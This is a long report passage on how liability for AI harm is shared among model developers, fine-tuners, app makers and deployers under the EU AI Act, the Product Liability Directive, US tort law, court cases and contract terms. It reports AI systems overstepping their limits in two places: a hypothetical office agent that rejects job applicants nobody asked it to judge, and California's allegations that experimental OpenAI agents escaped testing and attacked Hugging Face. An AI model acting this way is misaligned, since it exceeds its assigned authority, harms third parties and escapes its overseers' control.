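Schnurr tests the rules on invented cases in a paper from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members are regulators, companies and universities. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series the paper belongs to. CERRE says these companies bear no responsibility for the contents, but they could benefit from the paper's advice that routine updates should not create new duties. The cases are useful even to readers who disagree with that advice.

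In the clearest case, a company licenses a general-purpose system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description and CVs with a prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company has not changed any weights, but it has given the system a high-risk purpose, so it becomes the provider. This seems right, because the supplier may not know that anyone is using the system to choose employees.

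Another company buys a general assistant for all its staff. HR employees still rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and experience. Nobody decided to deploy a recruiting tool, and Schnurr finds it unclear whether the company has become the provider of one. He describes a similar problem at a university, where teachers use an assistant to write exam questions and sample answers, then mark students' work by hand.

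A strict reading would turn many ordinary employers into providers, each responsible for a conformity assessment of software it did not build. A loose reading would let a company avoid the rules by having a person copy the assistant's ranking at the end of the process. Summarising one CV seems far from the point where an employer becomes a provider, while scoring 20 applicants against each other seems close to it, even if a manager signs the final list.

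Changes to an existing high-risk system can be just as hard to classify. Schnurr imagines a retailer that buys software for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to judge existing employees for promotion. The retailer also feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos. It has probably made a substantial modification. Schnurr also considers smaller changes, such as retraining the software on the past year's applications, or using the seller's settings page to lower the score needed for the shortlist, which changes who gets an interview without changing any code. In another variant, the seller replaces the underlying model with a newer one, which significantly affects the system's accuracy. Whether any of these changes is substantial depends partly on what the original assessment allowed for.

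The hospital case is the most troubling. A hospital has linked four high-risk systems from different suppliers:

- One estimates each patient's risk before surgery.
- An anaesthesia system suggests how much of the drug to give, and is more cautious with high-risk patients.
- A ward monitor raises an alarm when a patient's vital signs get worse. It reacts to smaller changes in high-risk patients and larger ones in low-risk patients, so that nurses don't get too many false alarms.
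- A bed management system uses the monitor's predictions to help decide who needs intensive care and who can go home.

The supplier of the risk estimator then releases a routine update, which it had planned for in its original assessment. The update uses data from more patients and makes the estimates more accurate for elderly people. On its own, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward monitor's supplier tested its product with the old estimates, so the monitor may now work less well even though nobody has changed it.

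For example, the old version might have put a fairly healthy 80-year-old in the high-risk group, so that the monitor reacted to a small drop in her blood pressure. The new version correctly puts her in a lower group, so the monitor reacts only to a larger drop. If the monitor's supplier set the alarm levels to suit the old groups, the alarm could come too late.

It is hard to say who should have prevented this. The first supplier improved its product and followed its plan, while the monitor's supplier and the hospital changed nothing. No company made a substantial modification, so none has to repeat its conformity assessment. The suppliers must still monitor their products after sale, and the hospital must watch how well they work, so somebody might notice the late alarms. But they would struggle to explain the delay without knowing about the update.

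Schnurr's last difficulty concerns agents. If a supplier adds planning and tools to a general-purpose system, the system could do high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. Suppose a manager asks an office agent to clear her inbox, and it rejects several job applications because the applicants seem weak. The agent is now selecting employees, a purpose that neither its developer nor the manager chose. Schnurr argues that Article 25, which depends on identifying a company that changed the system's purpose, is poorly suited to purposes that emerge from an agent's own behaviour.

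### Is it enough to name one company?

The strongest point in the Act's favour is that it makes one company responsible for assessing the risk. In the earlier example, nobody checked the doses because C and D each relied on the other. Under the Act, one company would have to show that it had assessed this risk, and it couldn't excuse a failure by saying it expected another company to do so. If all four companies shared every duty equally, each could wait for the others to act.

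The Act also usually places the duties on a sensible company. Teichmann argues that responsibility should follow control and foreseeability. A can foresee that its model will sometimes get facts wrong, but it can't make sure that a pharmacist reads each answer. The company that gives a system its purpose is better placed to foresee who could be hurt and to arrange the checks.

This reasoning assumes that the danger lies within one company's system, but in the hospital it comes from the connection between two systems. Each supplier could meet its own duties while the combination became more dangerous. The hospital can switch the systems off, but it may be the least able to recognise the reason for doing so.

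Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial one. This would catch a system that drifts slowly away from its original assessment, but not a single update that improves one system and disrupts another that relies on it. To prevent that, the supplier would have to warn the companies that depend on its output, and Schnurr finds that the Act largely doesn't address how companies should tell each other about changes. It doesn't appear to require a company that modifies someone else's system to inform the original provider. It is also unclear whether the original provider has to look for such changes, which would be very difficult for a supplier with thousands of customers.

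CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), which summarises Schnurr's work, proposes that companies pass information to those they already have contracts with. This resembles the "one step back, one step forward" rule for food, and it allows for providers that may be unable to identify all their upstream suppliers. But the hospital's four suppliers may have contracts only with the hospital. The hospital would then receive the notice about the risk estimator and would have to realise that the notice mattered for the ward monitor.

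The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on classification cover linked systems and agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The guidelines could help settle whether the office agent was doing high-risk work, but somebody would still have to decide whether its developer or the manager's company was the provider.

### Which rules apply now

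The table shows the main dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| First bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency rules | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
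| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 25 and the logging duties for high-risk systems belong to the part of the Act that legislators postponed, so they will start to apply on the last two dates. As of December 2026, A must already inform the companies that build on its model, but D does not yet take on a provider's duties by putting its logo on the chatbot. Regulators have started to use the powers they do have. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

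The rules for hiring systems would otherwise have taken effect on 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments delaying them were in force by 29 July. According to the amending law, the rules were delayed because technical standards were missing and countries had not set up their regulators in time. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one of the standards, on quality management. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission was also late with its guidelines, and that more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause.

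If a company lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act will apply to it only after its design changes significantly. A recruiting tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the new rules, and its maker would have a reason to avoid significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

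Official guidelines could answer many of Schnurr's questions. In December 2025, the Commission said it would develop guidelines in 2026 on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). The Act requires guidance on both subjects, but the Commission does not appear to have published either set as of early December 2026. Companies that build hiring tools will need this guidance in less than a year.

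## Who is legally liable to the person harmed?

The AI Act lets regulators fine a company but gives the pharmacy's customer no right to compensation. She would have to claim damages under liability law, which differs between countries and usually lets her choose among several defendants. A claim against D, the pharmacy, is fairly conventional, but one against A, the model developer, raises questions that courts have barely begun to answer.

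### Suing for carelessness

In a negligence claim, the customer would first have to show that a company owed her a duty of care and breached it. D, as a pharmacy, plainly has to take care over doses, yet it switched off the high-dose filter and had no pharmacist check the answers. C built a medicines chatbot for the public and let it use an outdated leaflet, so she has a good claim against C too.

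B and A are harder to sue. She never dealt with either of them, and A sells a general-purpose model to companies in every industry. A court would have to decide whether A should have had people like her in mind. She would then need evidence of what a careful developer would have tested, and A holds most of it. Her claim against A would be much stronger if A's tests had shown that the model confuses adult and child doses and A had told nobody.

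To prove causation, she normally has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the breach. In the invented test results above, five in six dangerous answers would not have occurred without B's training, and four in six would not have occurred without C's prompt. Both fractions are above a half, so the training and the prompt each probably caused her overdose, and neither company could avoid liability by blaming the other.

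If B's training had instead raised the rate of dangerous answers only from 4% to 6%, the training would be responsible for a third of the overdoses. Yet each victim would fail to prove that it had probably caused hers. Courts have faced the same difficulty in cases about chemicals and disease, and some ask whether the exposure at least doubled the risk. Courts are also wary of deciding one person's case on statistics alone.

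The substitution test also doesn't quite fit the court's question, because it compares B's training with no training, whereas the court would compare it with careful training. If careful training on sound medical texts would have raised the rate to 5%, B's carelessness made little difference.

### Suing over a defective product

Under strict product liability, the customer only has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect injured her. American law recognises defects in the manufacture of a single item, in the design of a product and in its warnings. For design and warning defects, courts in many states ask whether the maker could reasonably have done better, which involves much of the same argument as proving carelessness.

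The chatbot also has to count as a product, and courts have usually refused to treat information as one. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an American appeals court rejected the claims of two people who needed liver transplants after they relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and ate poisonous mushrooms. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of the intended two to five minutes.

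A wrong dose on a screen resembles a wrong dose in a newspaper. The customer's best reply is that software generated this dose for her, using an old leaflet and no working filter, so she is complaining about the software and not about something a person published. That argument seems right, but it is easier to make about a missing filter than about a single wrong number.

If several companies are jointly and severally liable, she can recover the full amount from any one of them. Suppose she is owed €100,000 and a court would assign 20% of the responsibility to D, 40% to C, 30% to B and 10% to A. She can collect the full €100,000 from D, which then has to pursue the others for their shares. If C is bankrupt, the other liable companies bear its €40,000 share. If each company owed only its own share, C's bankruptcy would leave her with €60,000.

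Joint and several liability lets a victim collect full damages from any one of the companies legally responsible for the harm. When many companies helped build a product, this rule helps victims more than any tracing technology does, because they don't have to work out who contributed what. It is hard on a company that did little wrong but has money. Partly for that reason, many American states have restricted it. Florida abolished it for most claims in 2006, while California keeps it for costs such as medical bills but not for pain and suffering.

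### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU will soon apply strict liability to software throughout the supply chain. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that companies first market or put into service from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and expressly counts software as a product, and the law firm Covington (2025) explains that this includes AI. Older products stay under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a later substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones.

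Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't purely for work, or the loss of private data. Financial loss counts only if it results from such damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses from an AI agent. A job applicant unfairly rejected by software couldn't use the directive either.

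An overdose is a personal injury, so the pharmacy's customer could claim under it if C launched the chatbot after the start date. The companies' positions would be roughly as follows.

| Company | Position under the directive | Argument it might use |
|---|---|---|
| D | Manufacturer, because it put its brand on the chatbot | The chatbot was not defective |
| C | Manufacturer, because it developed the chatbot | The chatbot was not defective |
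| B | Maker of a component, and perhaps a substantial modifier of A's model | C's design caused the defect |
| A | Maker of a component | C's design caused the defect, or B's changes did |

Without its logo on the product, D would be a distributor and much less exposed to liability. If no manufacturer, importer or other responsible company in the EU could be identified, the customer could ask D to name one or to name its own supplier. D would be liable only if it failed to do so within a month. This gives every seller a reason to record who supplied it, as the "one step back" rule in food law requires of food businesses.

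A's hosted model counts as a component because the definition covers intangible items and digital services that a product needs to work. But A is liable only if the model was defective and made the chatbot defective. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect, and nobody knows what that means for a general-purpose model. A would argue that everyone expects such models to make mistakes, which is why C needed a filter. The customer would argue that A sold the model to companies it knew were giving medical advice.

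As component makers, A and B can also escape liability by proving that the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to its manufacturer's instructions. In the invented results, most of the danger arises only when B's training is combined with C's prompt. B could blame C's design, while C could blame B's model. The directive has no rule for dividing such an interaction between them, so courts will have to decide when "attributable" means entirely attributable and when it means partly.

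#### Changing someone else's model

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets it becomes liable as its manufacturer. If product safety law sets a test for what counts as "substantial", that test applies. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and must also affect the hazard or increase the risk.

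Whether B's fine-tuning was within A's control may depend on where B did it. The directive treats a change as within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised or consented to it. If B used A's fine-tuning service, A took part in the change and might remain liable for the result. If B downloaded A's open weights, A had no say in what B did, but a court could still ask whether a licence that permits modification amounts to consent.

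A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product its change did not affect. For example, a new owner who changed a car's brakes could use this defence if the steering then failed. B would struggle to use it, because fine-tuning can change weights throughout the model and nobody can identify the part that produces its answers about painkillers.

The directive doesn't cover non-commercial open-source software. If a hobbyist had published B's model, the customer couldn't use these rules against the hobbyist, but C would still be liable for building the model into its product.

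#### Evidence and presumptions

The directive's rules on proof are its most useful ones for a long chain of companies. Once the customer has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

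The court also presumes a defect if the customer shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, or that the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such damage. The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements, so the customer can't rely on a breach of them until they apply.

If the chatbot is defective and the injury is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. An overdose after the chatbot advised taking too much fits this description well. The court also presumes the defect or the causal link if proving it would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, for instance because of technical complexity, and the injured person shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

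Together, the rules shift much of the work of tracing responsibility from the victim to the companies. She doesn't have to run a substitution test, but C may have to if it wants to prove that the chatbot was safe.

The disclosure rule applies only to defendants, so if she sues only D, she may still need other national rules to obtain A's records. The rule also covers only evidence that a company has, and it is unclear whether a company that never kept a log has failed to disclose one. If it has not, she would have to rely on the other presumptions. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who could be liable, but the AI Act will require deployers to keep logs for only six months.

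#### Defences and claims between companies

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect came from software still under its control, including from a later update or the lack of a safety update. The developer of a hosted model therefore remains exposed to liability for as long as the service runs. If A's update changed how the model wrote doses and C's filter then missed them, A couldn't defend itself by showing that the old version was safe.

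Companies can also escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence might cover a previously unknown side effect of fine-tuning. It wouldn't cover wrong doses, because anyone could have looked for them, whether or not A did. Member states can withhold the defence. Covington reports that Finland's draft law would do so, while Croatia, Germany, the Netherlands and others keep it.

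Companies that share liability for the same damage can be jointly and severally liable, and D can't reduce what it owes the customer by proving that an outside party also contributed. A court can reduce her compensation if she was at fault herself, perhaps by ignoring the maximum dose printed on the packet. Nguyen and colleagues found in their experiment that people readily blame users, and that tendency could reduce what she receives.

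A company that has paid the customer can try to recover money from the others under national law. The one exception is that C can't recover its loss from B if B is a small enterprise and C agreed by contract not to pursue it. Covington notes that the German and Slovak drafts left this exception out, and that Germany considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such agreements. Contracts can also divide the cost between the companies in other ways, but they can't limit what any of them owes the customer.

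### Which countries have adopted the directive?

The directive takes effect through national laws, which countries must pass by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published less than four months before the deadline, found that most countries were well behind.

| Progress in late summer 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
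| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and it takes effect on 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Reed Smith expected the Netherlands and Slovakia to adopt theirs in the autumn too. Austria has since published a draft, but as of 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

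The delay matters because a person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. If the pharmacy were in a country that hadn't yet passed the new law, the customer would have to use the old one. Judges would have to interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as they could, and she might be able to claim against the state for being late, but neither is a good substitute for the new presumptions.

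National laws will also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the presumption for complicated cases easier to rely on, although the directive doesn't expressly allow countries to vary that threshold. Denmark wants to keep a separate rule requiring distributors to prove they were not careless. Denmark's draft also lets courts order companies to compile existing information into new documents, while Finland's, according to Covington, limits orders to how companies present evidence they already have. The Danish version would be far more useful if a product's records are scattered across four companies' logs.

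EU law has no comparable rules for harms the directive leaves out, such as financial loss. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among EU lawmakers over whether to revive a separate proposal on AI liability.

### How American law treats suppliers

The United States has no federal statute equivalent to the directive, so the customer would rely on state law. Two doctrines from older industries would affect her chances against A and B.

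The component-parts doctrine protects companies that supply sound parts. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the supplier is liable if the part itself was defective. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Otherwise, the maker of the finished product is responsible for how it used the part.

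In a well-known example, Vitek made jaw implants with Teflon from DuPont, and many broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont. The courts largely rejected their claims because Teflon was a safe material with many uses and DuPont had not designed the implants.

A would argue that its model is like Teflon, and the comparison is quite persuasive when the customer only sends text to the model and gets text back. It is weaker if A's engineers helped B choose its training data or helped C write its prompt, because that begins to look like substantial participation. It is also weaker if the model has the dangerous tendency before anyone adapts it, since a language model can give wrong doses at that stage, whereas Teflon does nothing until someone makes it into an implant.

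The learned-intermediary doctrine lets drug makers warn doctors, who know both the drug and the patient, instead of warning patients. Some states have a broader version for other products that lets a supplier rely on a knowledgeable business customer to pass on warnings.

If D's pharmacist checked every answer, A and C could argue that warning D about wrong doses was enough, because the pharmacist could correct the dose or ask about the customer's other tablets. But no professional checked the chatbot's answer before the customer saw it. C isn't a learned intermediary just because it is upstream of her, and a warning in A's technical documentation would never have reached her. A might still invoke the broader version of the doctrine by showing that it had warned C clearly and had good reason to expect C to act on the warning.

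### What courts have done so far

Only two of the cases below produced a decision against the public-facing company. The others were settled or have produced no final decision on liability.

| Case | Company the claim is against | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | The airline that used the chatbot | Tribunal ruled for the passenger in February 2024 |
| German case on Google's search summaries | The company that made and published the summaries | Court ruled against Google in June 2026 |
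| Garcia v. Character Technologies | The app maker and Google | Settled in January 2026, after a preliminary ruling |
| Mobley v. Workday | The software vendor | Judge let a claim proceed in July 2024 |
| California v. OpenAI | The developer that ran the agents | Filed in November 2026, no ruling |

#### Air Canada and Google

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and the airline refused to pay it. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars for negligently misleading him.

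The tribunal didn't need to know who had built the chatbot or what model it used. This suggests that D couldn't defend itself by blaming C. But a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts. Moffatt had also lost money on a ticket, so the tribunal didn't consider what a company owes someone a chatbot has physically injured.

In the German case, which Schneier (2026) describes in *AI and Liability*, Google argued that users could check its AI-written search summaries and knew not to trust them blindly. The court held Google liable anyway, because it saw the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. If D pointed to a disclaimer under the chatbot's answer, the customer could likewise argue that the answer was an expression of D's own business.

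Schneier thinks both decisions are right and that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. If a company would be liable for a human writer's mistakes, it shouldn't escape liability by replacing the writer with software. This rule is good for the person harmed, who can sue the company she dealt with, but it doesn't settle who should bear the cost in the end. Google makes both the search engine and the model behind the summaries, so the German court had no outside supplier to consider.

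#### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important American case for model developers began after Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot from Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

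Garcia argued that Google, which did not run the app, was liable as the maker of a component and for aiding the startup's wrongdoing. She based this argument on allegations that the founders had developed the underlying technology while working at Google, that Google knew it was dangerous, and that Google later supplied the startup with computing services and other support.

In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She held that the app could be a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also allowed the component claim against Google, because Garcia had alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

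At this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so nobody had yet proved what Google knew or did. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial, without disclosing the terms, so no court decided whether Google was liable. Future claimants can still use the order to support their arguments.

The order would also help the pharmacy's customer less than it might seem. Garcia alleged an unusually close relationship between Google and the startup. If A had only sold access to a standard model to C's supplier, the customer would have to prove that the model itself was defective. The customer would also have to show that a wrong dose is a fault in the app's design, but a court could easily see it as the kind of content that Judge Conway set apart.

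Being able to sue an upstream company matters more when the app maker runs out of money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), an article by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Disney opened the bidding for a licence to Character.AI's technology at $20 million. People with remaining claims against Character.AI may have to compete with its other creditors, and in a state such as Florida they usually couldn't make another defendant pay Character.AI's share.

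Other cases are testing similar arguments. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than 20 lawsuits pending against OpenAI in June. In one, Florida alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and suicides. Stan also reports that courts have refused to let chatbot companies use Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

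#### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected for every one. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplied software and that its customers made the decisions.

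On 12 July 2024, a federal judge in California let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). Mobley had alleged that employers handed over part of their traditional role by letting Workday's software recommend some applicants and reject others. Most agency disputes are about whether an employer is liable for someone acting on its behalf. American discrimination law also includes agents in its definition of an employer, so the agent itself can be liable.

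The ruling depends on what the software did rather than on Workday's place in the chain. By this reasoning, a company would not be an agent if an employer used its spreadsheet to sort applicants, because the company would not have made any decisions about them. In May 2025, the judge also allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

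If Mobley wins, the app maker in a hiring case could be liable to people it has no contract with. Mobley's theory would be much harder to use against the developer of a general-purpose model inside the software, because employers have not delegated anything to that developer. The theory also wouldn't help the pharmacy's customer, since it depends on the wording of discrimination law.

#### California v. OpenAI

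California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over events in which the company was allegedly both developer and operator. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet in July and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI had removed safeguards for testing, missed signs that the agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

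No court has ruled on any of this. If the allegations are true, no fine-tuner, app maker or outside customer stood between OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI could dispute what it should have foreseen and whether its precautions were adequate, but it would find it hard to argue that another company was responsible for taking them.

California's case relies on its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The state seeks penalties and court orders, so a victory would not compensate Hugging Face for its losses, though evidence from the case could help others who sue.

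VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, argue that AI companies have made such claims easier by warning so often about their own technology. Product liability depends partly on what a company could foresee, and a company that knew about a danger may face extra damages. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to discourage these warnings. The warnings can also help a company that acted on them, so A would be in the worst position if it had described the danger accurately and then done nothing about it.

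### Bills in Congress

On 30 September 2026, a bipartisan group of US senators called for legislation that would hold both the makers and the users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable when people misuse the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The senators argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

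The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, deals more directly with the chain. It would classify AI systems as products, so the customer would no longer have to persuade a court that software is one. It would also create a federal right to sue developers for defective designs and inadequate warnings. A deployer could be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. D's liability could depend on whether switching off the high-dose filter counted as a substantial modification.

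Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a bill from June 2025, would instead protect developers. If a doctor, lawyer or other professional used an AI tool to serve a client, the client generally couldn't sue the developer over the tool's errors, as long as the developer had published certain technical information about it. This extends the idea behind the learned-intermediary doctrine from warnings to liability as a whole. Protecting the developer makes sense if the professional can properly check the output. But if D's pharmacist had to approve hundreds of answers an hour, the bill could shield A and leave him as the "liability sink" that Porter and colleagues describe.

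Both bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, though their sponsors could introduce them again.

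## What do contracts between the companies change?

A court could order C, the app maker, to compensate the pharmacy's customer in full, even if B's careless fine-tuning caused most of the harm. Whether C can get the money back from B depends largely on the contract between them. Contracts also set out what each company may do with the model and what each must tell the others.

Most of these contracts are private, but model developers publish the standard terms they offer to businesses. Large customers can often negotiate better ones.

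### What developers ask for and what they promise

Developers usually attach a use policy to their contracts and make each customer responsible for the people it serves. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* lets a company build products on Claude only if the company and its users follow Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. The current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas. The policy requires a qualified person to review advice about medication, including doses, before an individual receives it. The individual must also know that AI produced the advice. General information about how a treatment works is exempt.

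If A sold its model on these terms, the pharmacy's chatbot would break them, because the customer asked about her own tablets and no pharmacist checked the answer. But D has no contract with A, so it would have to follow the rule only if B had put it in its contract with C and C had put it in its contract with D. If either left it out, D might never hear of the rule. A could still suspend B's access, and under terms like Anthropic's it would owe B nothing for the resulting losses.

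The policy does little to help trace responsibility, because Anthropic lets companies disclose that they use AI without naming the model. The customer would still not know that A existed.

Developers can also change their usage policies. According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, an earlier version of its policy applied the requirements for high-risk uses only to output that consumers see, not to dealings between businesses. The current version covers anyone who uses Claude to screen job applicants, for example, so a company that sells recruitment software to employers may have to add a human check. Anthropic normally gives 30 days' notice of changes to its commercial terms.

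Developers promise little about quality. Anthropic supplies its models "as is" and disclaims any warranty that the outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free". The customer has to judge whether the outputs suit its purpose. OpenAI promised slightly more in the May 2025 version of its business agreement, which warranted that its services would match their documentation. A wrong dose would breach that warranty only if the documentation had promised correct doses. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating health problems.

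OpenAI and Anthropic also cap their liability, normally at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows that OpenAI kept this cap in the version of its terms dated 1 January 2026. Anthropic's cap applies to negligence and strict product liability as far as the law allows.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses, usually when an outsider sues it. Anthropic and OpenAI indemnify business customers against claims that the service or its output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. Neither offers the same protection if the output injures someone. OpenAI's indemnity for outputs does not apply if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. It also does not apply if they combined the output with another company's product,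 an exception that, read literally, could apply to most apps.

In return, Anthropic's customers must cover its losses if someone sues it over a use that broke the policy. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers had to cover its losses from any claim related to an app they had built. The caps don't apply to these indemnities. If A used such terms, it would owe B at most a year's fees for a wrong dose, but B could owe A an unlimited amount.

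### Who has to tell whom?

An audit right lets one company inspect another's records or work. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, business customers could ask once a year for an independent auditor's report, but the audits covered security, not the accuracy of the models. Anthropic can require customers to provide information about how they use Claude, but its commercial terms give customers no right to see its test results.

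OpenAI had to notify customers of an update only if it "materially reduces the Services functionality". A customer then had five business days to decide whether to end the contract. An update that changed how the model writes doses, and so stopped C's filter from working, might not count as such a reduction.

The duties to report incidents mostly concern security. Customers of both companies must report unauthorised access to their accounts. Anthropic asks people to report inaccurate or harmful outputs but does not contractually require it. Neither contract appears to require the developer to warn other customers when one reports a fault.

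CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems* recommends that a buyer instead ask for advance notice of updates, a chance to test them before they reach users, and a way to return to the old version. The buyer should also have access to logs, a joint plan for handling incidents, and a way to keep working if the supplier becomes unavailable. Within one business day of a serious incident, the buyer should be able to show what changed, who was affected, and which controls worked. C couldn't do this with only the rights described above, because it couldn't make A explain what had changed.

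### Two studies of published terms

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines whether chatbot terms are fair to consumers in the EU. It covers ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat, using 21 documents as they stood on 6 November 2025. For each service, two people independently answered the same 59 questions. The pairs' answers differed in 86 places, and a team member with experience of legal terms helped them agree.

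All six companies could change their service without notice, although they gave 30 days' notice of changes to the terms. None promised any level of quality. All six made users solely responsible for the outputs, including when an outsider complained. Pandit and colleagues object that an output also depends on the model and on a system prompt that users can't control, which is a good reason not to hold users solely responsible.

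Mistral, which makes Le Chat, had terms that prohibited customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it. If C had accepted such a term, it could breach its contract by voluntarily telling a regulator about an overdose.

These terms were written for consumers, whom EU law protects against unfair terms. A business like C usually has less protection and may sign a different contract.

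*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examines terms closer to those a business would accept. It covers 14 documents for nine AI coding tools, as published in February 2026. Two researchers read the documents independently and compared their provisions on ownership, liability, data and delegated work.

The companies generally gave users rights in the generated code and made them responsible for checking it. Several also required users to indemnify them. Replit's indemnity covered any loss the company suffered because of someone's use of its platform, while Cursor's covered unauthorised use, breaches of the law and the content that users submitted. Anthropic's consumer terms capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid, whichever was greater. The sample is small and mixes consumer and business documents, so it shows the terms companies ask for, not those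 large customers accept after negotiating.

Treude also found that the terms treat an agent's actions as the user's own, no matter how much the agent did unprompted. OpenAI has since made this explicit in its November 2026 terms, which make customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf. If the office agent in Schnurr's example rejected job applicants while clearing a manager's inbox, the contract would leave the manager's company responsible, even though nobody there had asked the agent to reject anyone.

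### Who bears a $200,000 loss?

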